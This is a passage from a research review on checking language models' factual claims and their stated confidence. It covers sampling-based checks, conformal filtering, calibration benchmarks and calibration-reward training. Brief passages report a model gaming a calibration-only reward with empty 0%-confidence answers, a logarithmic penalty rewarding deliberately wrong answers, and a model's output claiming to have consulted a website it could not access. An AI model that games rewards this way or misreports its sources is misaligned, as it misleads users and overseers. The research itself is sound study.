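The procedure needs 18 new answers for every claim. Biographies in this study had about seven claims each, so checking one biography took nearly 130 answers, plus the calls to write questions and compare the answers' meanings. SelfCheckGPT with ChatGPT as judge needs about 160 judgements for a typical eight-sentence passage.

Fewer than 20 samples are often enough. With four, the correlation between SelfCheckGPT's scores and the annotators' fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. The small contradiction model was nearly as accurate as ChatGPT.

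Counting words is cheaper still. In *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025), the estimated probability of a word t is

p(t) = (count(t) + 1) / (total words + number of different words)

Suppose a biography and its 20 resamples contain 4,000 words, 1,000 of them distinct. A university name that appears only once gets a probability of 2 / 5,000, or 0.0004, while one that appears once in each of the 21 texts gets 0.0044. *SelfCheck-Eval* adds the probabilities of words with very similar meanings, so that a synonym doesn't look like an invention. This raised the score for finding false sentences in the GPT-3 biographies from 85.6 to 87.0.

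The same check did much worse on competition mathematics. Its score for recognising correct material fell from 59.0 to 14.6, and the score of SelfCheckGPT's contradiction model fell from 66.1 to 17.5. Part of the drop may only reflect a smaller share of correct material in the mathematics test, which would lower the score expected by chance.

### Writing from what several drafts share

Disagreement can also help edit a biography. In *Sample, Align, Synthesize*, Ghosh, Warraich and colleagues (2025) had a model write five biographies of the same person, then lined them up with an algorithm that biologists use to compare protein sequences. The drafts usually share several passages word for word. Where the wording differs between these passages, a second language model identifies which phrases mean the same thing. The program keeps text that appears in at least a chosen share of the drafts,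 and the second model repairs the grammar or declines if too little is left.

On 25 subjects, the texts produced by Ghosh and colleagues' method contained an average of 19.0 supported facts and 8.6 unsupported ones. Another method, which splits every draft into claims, kept 27.3 supported facts and 20.8 unsupported ones. Ghosh and colleagues' texts thus had about 12 fewer unsupported facts each, but also about 8 fewer supported ones. Their method also used 82% fewer tokens from the second model.

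The size of the improvement over a single draft is less clear. Ghosh and colleagues give the largest gain in precision as 31% in their abstract and 56% in their introduction. They also count a refusal as 100% precise, whereas Min and colleagues left refusals out of FActScore. The refusals were well placed, since drafts by Qwen2.5-72B averaged 68% precision, but only 31% for the people the method declined to write about.

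Consensus was most effective when a question had no true answer. When asked for references that support a false scientific claim, Qwen2.5-72B answered 76% of the time. This fell to 11% when the program kept only text found in at least half of the drafts, probably because the invented references differed between drafts.

### Deleting claims until the error rate is guaranteed

Ghosh and colleagues leave the threshold to the user, who can't know in advance how many errors it will let through. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique, chooses the threshold from examples that somebody has already checked. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, used it to delete uncertain claims so that

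P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

where α is the error rate the user will accept. Each claim needs a confidence score, which can be the number of resampled answers that support it.

Suppose a checker has nine biographies with every claim marked true or false, and each claim has a score from 0 to 10. For each biography, the checker finds the lowest cut-off that removes all the false claims. If its highest-scoring false claim has a score of 6, the cut-off is 6, and every claim with a score of 6 or less goes. Say the nine cut-offs, in order, are 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 6, 8 and 10. The rule is to use the cut-off in position

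k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where n is the number of checked biographies and the brackets mean rounding up. For an error rate of 20%, k is 8 and the cut-off is 8. The guarantee works because the tenth biography is equally likely to take any place in the order. There is at least an 80% chance that the cut-off it needs is no higher than the eighth of the other nine.

The tenth biography is the chemist's. Her nationality and profession score 10, her birthplace 7, her university 6 and a prize 2. The filter removes the university and the prize, which are false, but also the birthplace, which is correct. If the user wants an error rate of 10%, k is 9 and the cut-off rises to 10, because the model repeated one false claim in all ten samples. That cut-off deletes every claim in every biography. The guarantee still holds, since an empty biography contains no errors, but the filter is useless at this level.

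In Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments with GPT-4, the filter raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims. Better confidence scores let the filter keep more text, but the guarantee holds even if the scores are poor.

The guarantee depends on the checked people and the new ones being exchangeable, which means roughly that they come from the same population in no particular order. A filter calibrated on people with Wikipedia pages has no guarantee for job applicants. "Correct" also means correct according to whoever or whatever checked the examples. The guarantee is an average, so a filter that is right 80% of the time overall could be right 95% of the time about celebrities and much less often about obscure people.

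*Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024) addresses this last problem by adapting the filter to the prompt. In a test on 8,516 names from Wikipedia, the filter kept more claims about people with frequently viewed pages than about others. But the confidence scores separated true claims from false ones so poorly that the main experiment allowed up to three false claims per biography. A stricter rule would have deleted too much text or made the guaranteed probability too low. Three false claims could include an invented conviction, so this guarantee does little to protect the person described.

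Deleting claims can also damage what remains. If a filter removes the sentence that names the chemist's employer, the next sentence may still say that she left "the company" in 1990. A language model can rewrite the text to fix this, but it may add new errors. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, therefore select whole answers. They score each claim assuming the earlier ones are true, multiply the scores, and accept an answer only if the product exceeds a calibrated cut-off. The system can also decline to answer. Ten claims with scores of 0.95 have a product of 0.60, so a long biography needs very high scores to pass. In tests on biographies and mathematics, they report the same kind of guarantee as filtering and more useful answers, especially where claims depend on one another.

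### Errors that never vary

A false answer that a model repeats ten times has a semantic entropy of 0, just like a well-known fact. If ChatGPT told the same story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen in several accounts, as noyb claims, a check based on agreement might have made the accusation look reliable.

A model can learn consistent errors even from true text, because some details often appear together. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, tested how well detectors catch such errors by planting links between surnames and personal details. They invented 20,000 people with six details each, such as a birthplace and an employer, and trained small models on biographies of half of them. A setting, ρ, controlled how strongly surnames predicted the details. At ρ = 0, each person's details were random. At ρ = 0.9, the surname determined a detail 90% of the time, much as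 a surname ending in "-kov" suggests a Russian birthplace.

Wang and colleagues then asked for the birthplaces of people from the training text and of people they had created by changing a middle name. The second group didn't exist, so any birthplace the model gave for them was invented. The detectors had to tell the two groups apart using token probabilities, the model's attention to earlier words, or a classifier trained on its internal activity. Some did well at ρ = 0, but their performance fell sharply as ρ rose. The same happened when the researchers trained SmolLM2-1.7B, an existing language model, on the invented people.

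Semantic entropy wasn't tested on these models, but it would probably fail too. If a model gives the city suggested by the surname in nine of ten answers, the entropy is only 0.33 nats.

The models' confidence was more reasonable than the test implies. At ρ = 0.9, a guess based on the surname would be right at least nine times in ten for a new person from the same imaginary population, but the test counts every such guess as a hallucination because the person doesn't exist. It therefore shows that the detectors couldn't distinguish remembering a birthplace from inferring it, but not that the models were badly calibrated. The harm falls on people whose surnames suggest the wrong city, because the models are just as confident about them. A conformal filter can meet its target on average while making most of its errors about these people.

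Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this for a simplified kind of model. In part of their artificial data, a pattern predicts the right label 99% of the time. A model that generalises well must learn this pattern, so it is also confident about cases it has never seen. No fixed confidence threshold below a certain level will catch those cases. A model that only memorised its examples would be easy to check but useless on new cases.

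Training models to answer "I don't know" didn't solve the problem. As ρ rose, models declined fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Models with a billion parameters did no better than those with 100 million.

The researchers looked for the same effect in larger models by asking GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and two smaller open models each question in SimpleQA ten times. They measured how strongly the names in a question and in the model's usual answer were linked on Wikipedia by dividing the number of articles that mention both by the number that mention either. One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but a model named the Association for Computing Machinery. The Association's link with the phrase "computer scientist" was about eight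 times as strong as the Academy's (0.079 compared with 0.010).

Questions with stronger links tended to get more consistent answers and higher self-rated confidence. Wang and colleagues also tried the detectors from the earlier experiment on the two smaller models, and most did barely better than chance on the questions with the strongest links. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the planted surnames, because questions with strong links may differ from the others in ways the researchers didn't control. Wikipedia is also only a stand-in for the models' training data.

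## Asking a model for a probability, and what the number reflects

Comparing repeated answers can't expose a false claim that a model makes every time. A user can instead ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, which takes one more question and no access to token probabilities. Recent models usually give higher numbers for right answers than for wrong ones, but the numbers tend to be too high on difficult questions and can change when the user rewords the request. Researchers disagree about whether the number reflects real information about correctness or only the way people express confidence.

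### P(True), P(IK) and a plain request for a number

Suppose a model has answered that the obscure chemist was born in Lyon. P(True) is the probability the model gives that this answer is correct after reading both the question and the answer. P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is the probability the model gives that it can answer the question correctly, based on the question alone. Both terms come from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022). *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi et al., 2026) cites that work as evidence that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers.

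P(True) and P(IK) need different tests because P(True) rates a single answer, while P(IK) rates the model's chance of answering the question correctly. If the model names the right birthplace in three of ten attempts, its P(IK) should be 30%. Its P(True) should be high for the three right answers and low for the seven wrong ones. A researcher who can see token probabilities can ask the model whether an answer is true or false and use the probability of the word "True" as P(True). Without that access, the researcher has to ask the model to write out a number, which makes P(True) a form of stated confidence.

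In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian and colleagues asked chatbots to state a probability. According to Meyer and colleagues, this number could be a better guide than the model's token probabilities. That was useful because many companies hide token probabilities, and post-training can make them less well calibrated.

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) asked four models how confident they were in their answers to five sets of questions. Every model gave its confidence in multiples of 5, and most of the numbers were between 80% and 100%. Telling a model "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" made little difference to its numbers or its accuracy. Later researchers cite this study for finding that stated confidence is often too high.

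### Fifteen models and one human volunteer

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Bench*, put 200 new multiple-choice questions to 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They keep the questions private so that developers can't train on them. A quarter of the questions are about physical events, such as where a marble ends up when somebody turns over a mug with a hole in the bottom. Another quarter need exact arithmetic. Fifty ask for a particular word in a well-known text, for example the fifth word of Chapter Seven of *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets*. The remaining fifty ask about things a model should have no way of knowing, such as the colour of a kiosk on a Madrid street corner on April 1, 2026.

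The model picks one of four options and states the probability that its choice is right. The table gives some of the Brier scores. The second-to-last row is calculated and applies at any accuracy.

| | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.103 |
| Human volunteer | 0.105 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 0.117 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.121 |
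| GPT-5, low reasoning | 0.141 |
| Random guesses, always stating 25% | 0.188 |
| Any answers, always stating 50% | 0.250 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.367 |

Five of the 15 models scored worse than the random guesser. This does not necessarily show poor calibration, although ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat it as a sign of that. A perfectly calibrated set of answers can score 0.24, as the ten biography claims all rated 60% did. The result for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is clearer evidence of poor calibration, because the model would have scored better by stating 50% for everything. Nearly all its numbers were either close to 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it was severely overconfident about physical events and words in texts.

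The published Brier scores don't support the study's main finding, that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, with 82.7% of its answers right, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues name Claude Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated. But the two models have the same published Brier score, and that score rewards accuracy as well as calibration.

The human volunteer's results show the difference between accuracy and self-knowledge more clearly. With internet access and one minute per question, the volunteer got only 70.5% right but scored almost as well as Gemini. If each had given their overall accuracy as their confidence in every answer, the volunteer would have scored 0.208 and Gemini 0.143. By varying their confidence from question to question, the volunteer cut that score by about half and Gemini by just over a quarter. One volunteer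 can't represent people in general, though.

Larger models scored better than smaller ones from the same generation. Consistent with this, ffrench-Constant and colleagues report that Xiong and colleagues found calibration tends to improve with capability. Newer models weren't always better, since Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 models. The test predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

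The better models often stated 25% confidence on the questions that should have been unanswerable, but they were right much more often than that. Their caution was sensible, but the answer options may have contained clues that helped them. The scores of some OpenAI models may be slightly off because these models declined some questions about texts for copyright reasons, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues counted every refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence.

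### Guessing a stranger's age at death

Most tests can check only whether an answer was right, not what probability the model should have given it. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LifeEval, a test in which the right probability is known. The prompt gives a person's sex and current age, and the model guesses their age at death. The model then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth.

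The researchers calculate the true probability from American life tables. If the model guesses age k with a margin of r years, the probability is

p = Σ Sᵢ × qᵢ, for every age i from k − r to k + r

where Sᵢ is the chance of living to age i, and qᵢ is the chance that someone who reaches that age dies at it. Suppose 3% of men like the one described die at each of the ages 84, 85 and 86. A guess of 85 with a margin of one year is then right 9% of the time. Widening the margin makes the task easier without changing the subject.

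Michael and colleagues tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. With a margin of one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, while the true probability was 9.6%. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5%, while the true probability was 92.0%. People show the same pattern, which psychologists call the hard–easy effect. It can arise without vanity, because confidence changes less than accuracy as a task gets harder.

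Five of the models were reasoning models and six were ordinary chat models.

| LifeEval average | Reasoning models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| True probability that the guess is right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation between stated and true probability | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Stated numbers that are multiples of 5% | 61.1% | 91.4% |

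The chat models guessed ages almost as well as the reasoning models, but were much worse at judging how accurate their guesses were. Claude Haiku 3 stated a probability of 79.8% on average, when the true figure was 53.0%. The prompt asked all the models to think step by step, so writing out reasoning was not enough to close the gap. But the reasoning models were also mostly newer, so training in reasoning may not explain the difference.

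Across the same study's five sets of ordinary questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles and when judging whether someone else's answer was true, but underconfident on science questions and reading comprehension. A single figure for overconfidence therefore depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

LifeEval provides little evidence about how well models judge their claims about named people. A model can estimate its uncertainty about an unnamed man's lifespan from general statistics, and it may have seen the life tables in training. But to judge its claim about the chemist's birth year, it needs to determine whether it has memorized that particular year.

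### The same answer, rated again in other words

Meyer and colleagues tested two newer models, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, on 99 trivia questions. They compared a number the model gave with its answer, a P(True) rating it gave afterwards, and the answer's agreement with three more answers to the same question. The table gives the AUROC of each.

| Source of confidence | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
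|---|---|---|
| Number given with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True) rating afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Both kinds of stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones very well. Agreement did worse, partly because the models repeated some of their errors. Four of DeepSeek's nine wrong answers, and two of Sonnet's eight, matched all three of the extra answers. Three samples also allow only four possible scores, so this is a weak version of the method. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy ranked claims in GPT-4's biographies better than asking the model directly. With only eight or nine errors per model, the new result can't settle which method is better.

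Meyer and colleagues then kept the answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in two other ways, once as the probability that the answer was right and once as the probability that it was wrong. The ratings moved by 4 to 8 percentage points on average. For between 4% and 9% of answers, the rating crossed 80%, so a program that hides answers rated below 80% would show or hide these depending on the wording. Some of the changes in Sonnet's ratings may be random, because Sonnet ran at its provider's default temperature.

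Direct instructions can change a model's stated confidence much more. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, added eleven notes to a request for confidence, each written to produce a different level. For some questions, a model stated over 75% after one note and under 25% after another. The "cautious GPT" prompt of 2023 may have had little effect because it described a personality rather than specifying a number.

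Errors in the answer key can also make a model look overconfident. The key for one trivia question listed ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors. A model correctly answered eight, but the automatic marking counted it as wrong. After Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error, measured accuracy rose from 86% to 91% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 92% for Sonnet, and both models looked much better calibrated.

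### Confidence in each claim of a biography

These tests all use short answers. Meyer and colleagues also ran a small experiment with biographies, using 20 names from the list that Min and colleagues compiled for FActScore. DeepSeek Flash wrote five claims about each person and gave each one a confidence score. Sonnet then compared the claims with each person's Wikipedia article without seeing the scores.

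Sonnet marked 20 of the 100 claims as contradicted. The researchers checked these verdicts by hand and overturned 15. In the end, the articles supported 83 claims, contradicted five and didn't settle the other 12.

Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.88, so a supported claim usually scored higher than a contradicted one. But someone reading "83%" beside a claim would probably believe it, and one of the five contradicted claims scored at least 90%.

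The numbers look well calibrated if the 12 unsettled claims are left out. Of the remaining 88, 94% were true, and the model's average confidence in them was 91%. But some of the unsettled claims may be inventions, and if all 12 were false, only 83% of the 100 claims would be true. The model also only had to write five claims per person, so it could choose the ones it was most likely to get right. A full-length biography would contain more doubtful details, and we can't tell from this experiment whether the model would give them lower confidence.

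### When the model works out its confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when a user asks for it, or it might assess each answer as it finishes writing it and store the result. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues tested these possibilities in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), mainly on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from their employer, Google DeepMind.

One experiment used a prompt containing a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating, ending in a colon. The model processes text in order, so its internal activity at the line break can't depend on the request. If that activity affects the rating, the model must have begun assessing its answer before it processed the request.

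The researchers took the activity at the line break after an answer the model had rated as doubtful and inserted it at the same place after an answer the model had rated highly. The model then stated a lower confidence in the second answer, though the question and answer were unchanged. The opposite swap raised its confidence, and swaps at the very next token had no such effect.

They also cut connections between parts of the prompt. When they stopped the final colon from drawing on the line break, up to about 21% of the model's ratings changed. When they stopped the colon from drawing directly on the question and answer, about 10% changed, no more than in a control test. The model therefore seems to retrieve a stored assessment. Most ratings stayed the same even when the colon couldn't draw on the line break, so the model probably has other routes to the number as well. Experiments on a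 smaller Qwen model and on Magistral Small, a reasoning model, also pointed to the line break.

Kumaran and colleagues also tested whether the stored assessment was just a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Six measures of token probability combined explained only 10% of the variation in the stated ratings, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. The researchers conclude that the model makes "a richer evaluation" of whether the answer fits the question.

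A stated confidence rating can draw on more than token probabilities without being more accurate. The ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 for telling right answers from wrong ones, while the average token probability of the answer had 0.75.

### Two nearly perpendicular directions

Miao and Ungar looked inside Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters for information about correctness that isn't reflected in the probability a model states. They had each model answer each question 50 times and measured the share of correct answers. They trained a simple predictor to estimate this share from the model's internal activity before it began to answer. In Qwen2.5-7B, the estimates had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy.

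They trained a second predictor to estimate the confidence the model would state when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. Each predictor looks for a particular direction in the model's activity. The cosine of the angle between two directions u and v measures how similar they are:

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine between two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. In the Qwen model, the cosine stayed below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has useful information about its accuracy but doesn't use it when it states a number.

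Perpendicular directions alone can't prove this, because the two signals in a model could still rise and fall together. On a chart of people's heights and shoe sizes, for example, the axes are perpendicular, yet tall people tend to wear larger shoes. Miao and Ungar recognise that comparing single directions can miss shared structure, so they also compared sets of ten directions. These were almost as far apart as random sets, which strengthens their case.

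Miao and Ungar got a less clear result when they compared average activity for high and low values of each signal. The cosine reached 0.26, so the signals overlapped somewhat. When the prompt asked the model both to rate its chances and to solve the problem, the cosine fell as low as −0.63. They attribute this to interference from reasoning, but the prompt asked for the rating first, and they recorded the activity before the model had written anything. The reversal must therefore come from how the model processed the prompt.

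They then used steering to change Mistral's stated confidence on mathematics problems, which averaged 23% with strong negative steering and 99% with strong positive steering. In this test the model only rated its chances and did not solve the problems, so steering could change the number without affecting any solutions.

To improve calibration, they chose a different steering strength for each question. The first predictor estimated how likely the model was to answer correctly, and they steered the stated confidence towards that estimate. The table shows the expected calibration error on mathematics problems.

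| Model | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9% | 3.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0% | 10.7% |

The errors fell to between about a third and a tenth of their original size. But most of the improvement came from the predictor, which the researchers trained on questions with known answers. A developer could show the user the predictor's estimate directly. The experiment shows that the model contains the missing information and that its stated number can be changed, but not that the model has learned to connect the two.

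Separating P(IK) from P(True) makes these findings easier to reconcile with Kumaran and colleagues'. Miao and Ungar asked for a rating before the model answered (P(IK)), whereas Kumaran and colleagues asked about an answer already in the prompt (P(True)). A model may be poor at predicting whether it will succeed and still detect errors in an answer once it has one. The two groups also used models of different sizes, so the comparison doesn't prove this explanation.

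### Finding an error without knowing the right answer

A signal that detects a model's errors may not help correct them. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained predictors to tell whether seven small models' trivia answers were right, using the models' internal activity. The predictors did better than chance in the larger models. The researchers then shifted each model's internal activity along the predictor's direction, at six strengths, but this didn't correct any wrong answers in any model.

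This result is less surprising than it sounds, because making a model's activity look more like that of a correct answer can't supply the chemist's birth year if the model never learned it. Steering might have led the models to decline to answer, which would also have prevented a false statement, but the test counted only right answers as successes. Roy and colleagues also steered at only one layer and one point in the text, so a different intervention might work better.

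The predictors weren't especially good detectors either. For Qwen2.5-7B, the predictor had an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 0.75 for the answer's token probability. But the predictor can flag a question before the model has written anything.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) give a reason to expect that models can check some facts they can't produce. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to recognise the right answer before they could supply it. With further training on unrelated facts, their ability to supply the answer also faded sooner than their ability to recognise it.

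Judging a proposed answer requires only a yes or no, so a low P(True) could be informative even when the model can't produce a better answer. But a model's own mistakes may be harder for it to reject than the false answers in this experiment, because its mistakes are the answers it found most plausible.

Davidson and colleagues also replaced old answers with new ones in the training text. The models began to give the new answers, but they accepted both old and new as correct when asked to check them. A model trained on news of somebody's new job might therefore still confirm that the person holds the old one.

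### Does the number only imitate people?

Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026) argue in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a stated confidence is just more generated text, and that a model has "learned how people express confidence, not how often they are right". They present no new data on confidence, and they write for a company that is developing a different kind of model for quantitative decisions.

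The best evidence for imitation is that models, like people, tend to round their probabilities. Michael and colleagues found that most of the stated numbers were multiples of 5%, while fewer than 1% of the token probabilities they examined were. Models have clearly learned this habit from human text. But rounding can't show that a number has no basis, since a forecaster who rounds 83% to 85% still knows something about the weather.

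Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, tried to trace a model's stated confidence to its training texts. For each trivia answer, they retrieved ten training texts that shared words with the question and answer, and ten that shared words with the request for a probability. They estimated which texts had more influence on the number. A text counted as influential if training on it would change the model in a similar way to training the model to state that number.

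In OLMo2-13B, texts about the subject had more influence than texts about confidence in about 44% of comparisons, compared with about 54% in OLMo-7B and 59% in OLMo2-7B (percentages calculated from the published ratios). Only the largest model therefore fits the imitation account, and the difference is modest.

The results hardly changed when Xia and colleagues left the stated number out of the calculation. They take this as a sign that the method is robust, but it is also a weakness, because it suggests that the method measures influence on the surrounding question and prompt more than on the number.

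If a model only copied confident phrases without regard to the answer, its stated numbers should not be higher for right answers. The AUROCs in Meyer and colleagues' test and the 0.94 correlation on LifeEval are hard to explain that way. The experiments on Gemma are stronger evidence, because changing the stored assessment of an answer changed the stated confidence. These results support the view that models learn the style and usual range of the numbers from people, but that the number given depends partly on real information about the answer.

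That information may not be about the particular answer, however. People sound less sure about obscure subjects, and a model could get a good AUROC by doing the same, since it makes more errors about obscure people. Miao and Ungar cite Seo and colleagues (2026), who trace some overconfidence to ratings that depend too little on the answer. Gemma's rating does depend on the answer, because it fell to the lowest category when Kumaran and colleagues scrambled the model's representation of the answer. But that shows only that the rating responds to a badly damaged answer, not that it can distinguish Lyon from Geneva. A better test for biographies would compare ratings of true and false claims about the same person, so that the person's fame couldn't explain a difference in the ratings.

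## Training models to state how sure they are

A model's stated confidence can reflect real information about an answer and still be far too high. Developers can try to correct this in post-training by rewarding or penalising the model for its stated confidence as well as its answer. Researchers have done this with small open models, which became much better calibrated on questions like those they trained on. The improvement carries over only partly to unfamiliar questions, and one carefully planned attempt failed completely.

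### Why honest confidence earns the most

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models with a method they call RLCR, or reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model reasons about a question, gives an answer, considers what could be wrong with it, and states a probability q that it is right. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

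R = c − (q − c)²

The subtracted term is the Brier score for a single answer. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.99 for a right answer and −0.81 for a wrong one.

If the answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The model does best with q = p, because any other value of q subtracts from p². Since p² rises with p, the model also gains by choosing its most likely answer.

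Suppose the model assigns a 50% probability to the obscure chemist having been born in Lyon, 30% to Geneva and 20% to Turin. The table compares RLCR with the usual way to train reasoning models, which rewards only correctness.

| Answer | Stated confidence | Average reward, correctness alone | Average reward, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyon | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Lyon | 90% | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Lyon | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |
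| Geneva | 30% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Atlantis | 0% | 0 | 0 |

Both rewards favour Lyon. But the correctness reward is the same whatever confidence the model states, so training does nothing to keep that confidence accurate. Under RLCR, answering "Lyon" with 100% confidence earns no more on average than answering "Atlantis" with 0% confidence.

A reward for calibration alone would be worse than either. A model that answered "Atlantis" with 0% confidence would get a perfect score of 0, while one that answered "Lyon" with an honest 50% would get −0.25. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which were perfectly calibrated but never right.

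With a logarithmic penalty, q = p is still the best number to state, but the penalty has no upper limit. If the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right, the model gets a higher reward by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game with five options, little evidence and a way to opt out. The model trained with the logarithmic penalty opted out nearly every time, while the one trained with RLCR guessed 34.4% of the draws correctly. The logarithmic version didn't collapse on ordinary questions, so the problem seems to depend on the data.

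Unlike the grading thresholds that Kalai and colleagues propose, RLCR doesn't encourage a model to decline to answer. An answer with honestly stated confidence earns p² on average, where p is the probability that the answer is correct, and "I don't know" earns nothing, so the model does best by always answering. It still makes false statements, but reports low confidence in them.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

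Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from different paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs. A third of the questions included both paragraphs needed for the answer, a third only one, and a third neither, so training regularly included questions the model couldn't answer reliably.

The unfamiliar tests in the table cover trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. SimpleQA is one of the six.

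| | HotpotQA: right | HotpotQA: calibration error | Six unfamiliar tests: right | Six unfamiliar tests: calibration error | SimpleQA: right | SimpleQA: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 13.5% | 0.81 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 12.4% | 0.88 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 12.1% | 0.34 |

On familiar questions, RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error with almost no loss of accuracy. Its confidence scores also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better, with an AUROC of 0.69 compared with 0.50 for the correctness reward. On unfamiliar questions, training with the correctness reward worsened the model's calibration, whereas RLCR roughly halved the original error.

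Results varied widely between tests around these averages. RLCR's calibration error was 0.06 on TriviaQA but 0.30 on CommonsenseQA, where the model was right 91% of the time but its stated confidence was much too low. The model trained for correctness had a lower error there, 0.09, but only because it was confident about everything and the questions were easy.

Of these tests, SimpleQA has the questions most like those about a little-known person, because it asks for obscure facts. The RLCR model was still badly overconfident on it. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.24, and it would have scored 0.11 by stating 12% confidence for every answer.

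One SimpleQA question asks who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018. The winner was Annick Bricaud. Before training, the model named Lisa Levin with 95% confidence, and after training for correctness it named Laurence C. Smith with 100%. The RLCR model named a "Dr. David W. Schiedek" with 25%, and its output described him as not well known in oceanography. The low confidence gives readers good reason to distrust that answer, but it is as false as the other two. The output also stated that the society's website gave no information about the winner, although the model could not access the website.

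Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues prompted the model trained for correctness to reason about its uncertainty in the same way, its error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 even without that reasoning.

### Supervised training without a true probability to copy

In reinforcement learning, the model has to generate many answers to each question, 32 in this case. Supervised fine-tuning can take less computation, but it usually needs a correct confidence level for the model to copy. Nobody knows the true probability that a model will answer a given question correctly, so researchers have used substitutes. *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* used the model's accuracy on a group of similar questions. The SaySelf method uses consistency among many sampled answers, and LACIE uses a model to judge which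 answers are confident.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, found a way to do without a substitute. After the model has answered, they read the probabilities w₀ to w₁₀₀ that it assigns to writing 0%, 1% and so on up to 100%. The training penalty is

Σ wᵢ × (c − i/100)²

If the answer is wrong, and the model has a 70% chance of writing "90%" and a 30% chance of writing "20%", the penalty is 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 0.04, or about 0.58. This penalty is the calibration half of RLCR's reward, averaged over every number the model might write. Over many answers, the model does best by always writing the percentage closest to its actual chance of being right.

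Li and colleagues trained three assistant models on HotpotQA. The table gives the average calibration error over HotpotQA and four unfamiliar tests.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| LACIE | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| SaySelf | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| ConfTuner | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.19 |

ConfTuner also needed only 2,000 sampled answers, compared with 100,000 for LACIE and nine million for SaySelf. But Li and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing. The results also vary a lot by model. Even on HotpotQA, Qwen's error fell only from 0.63 to 0.42, while Llama's fell from 0.48 to 0.04.

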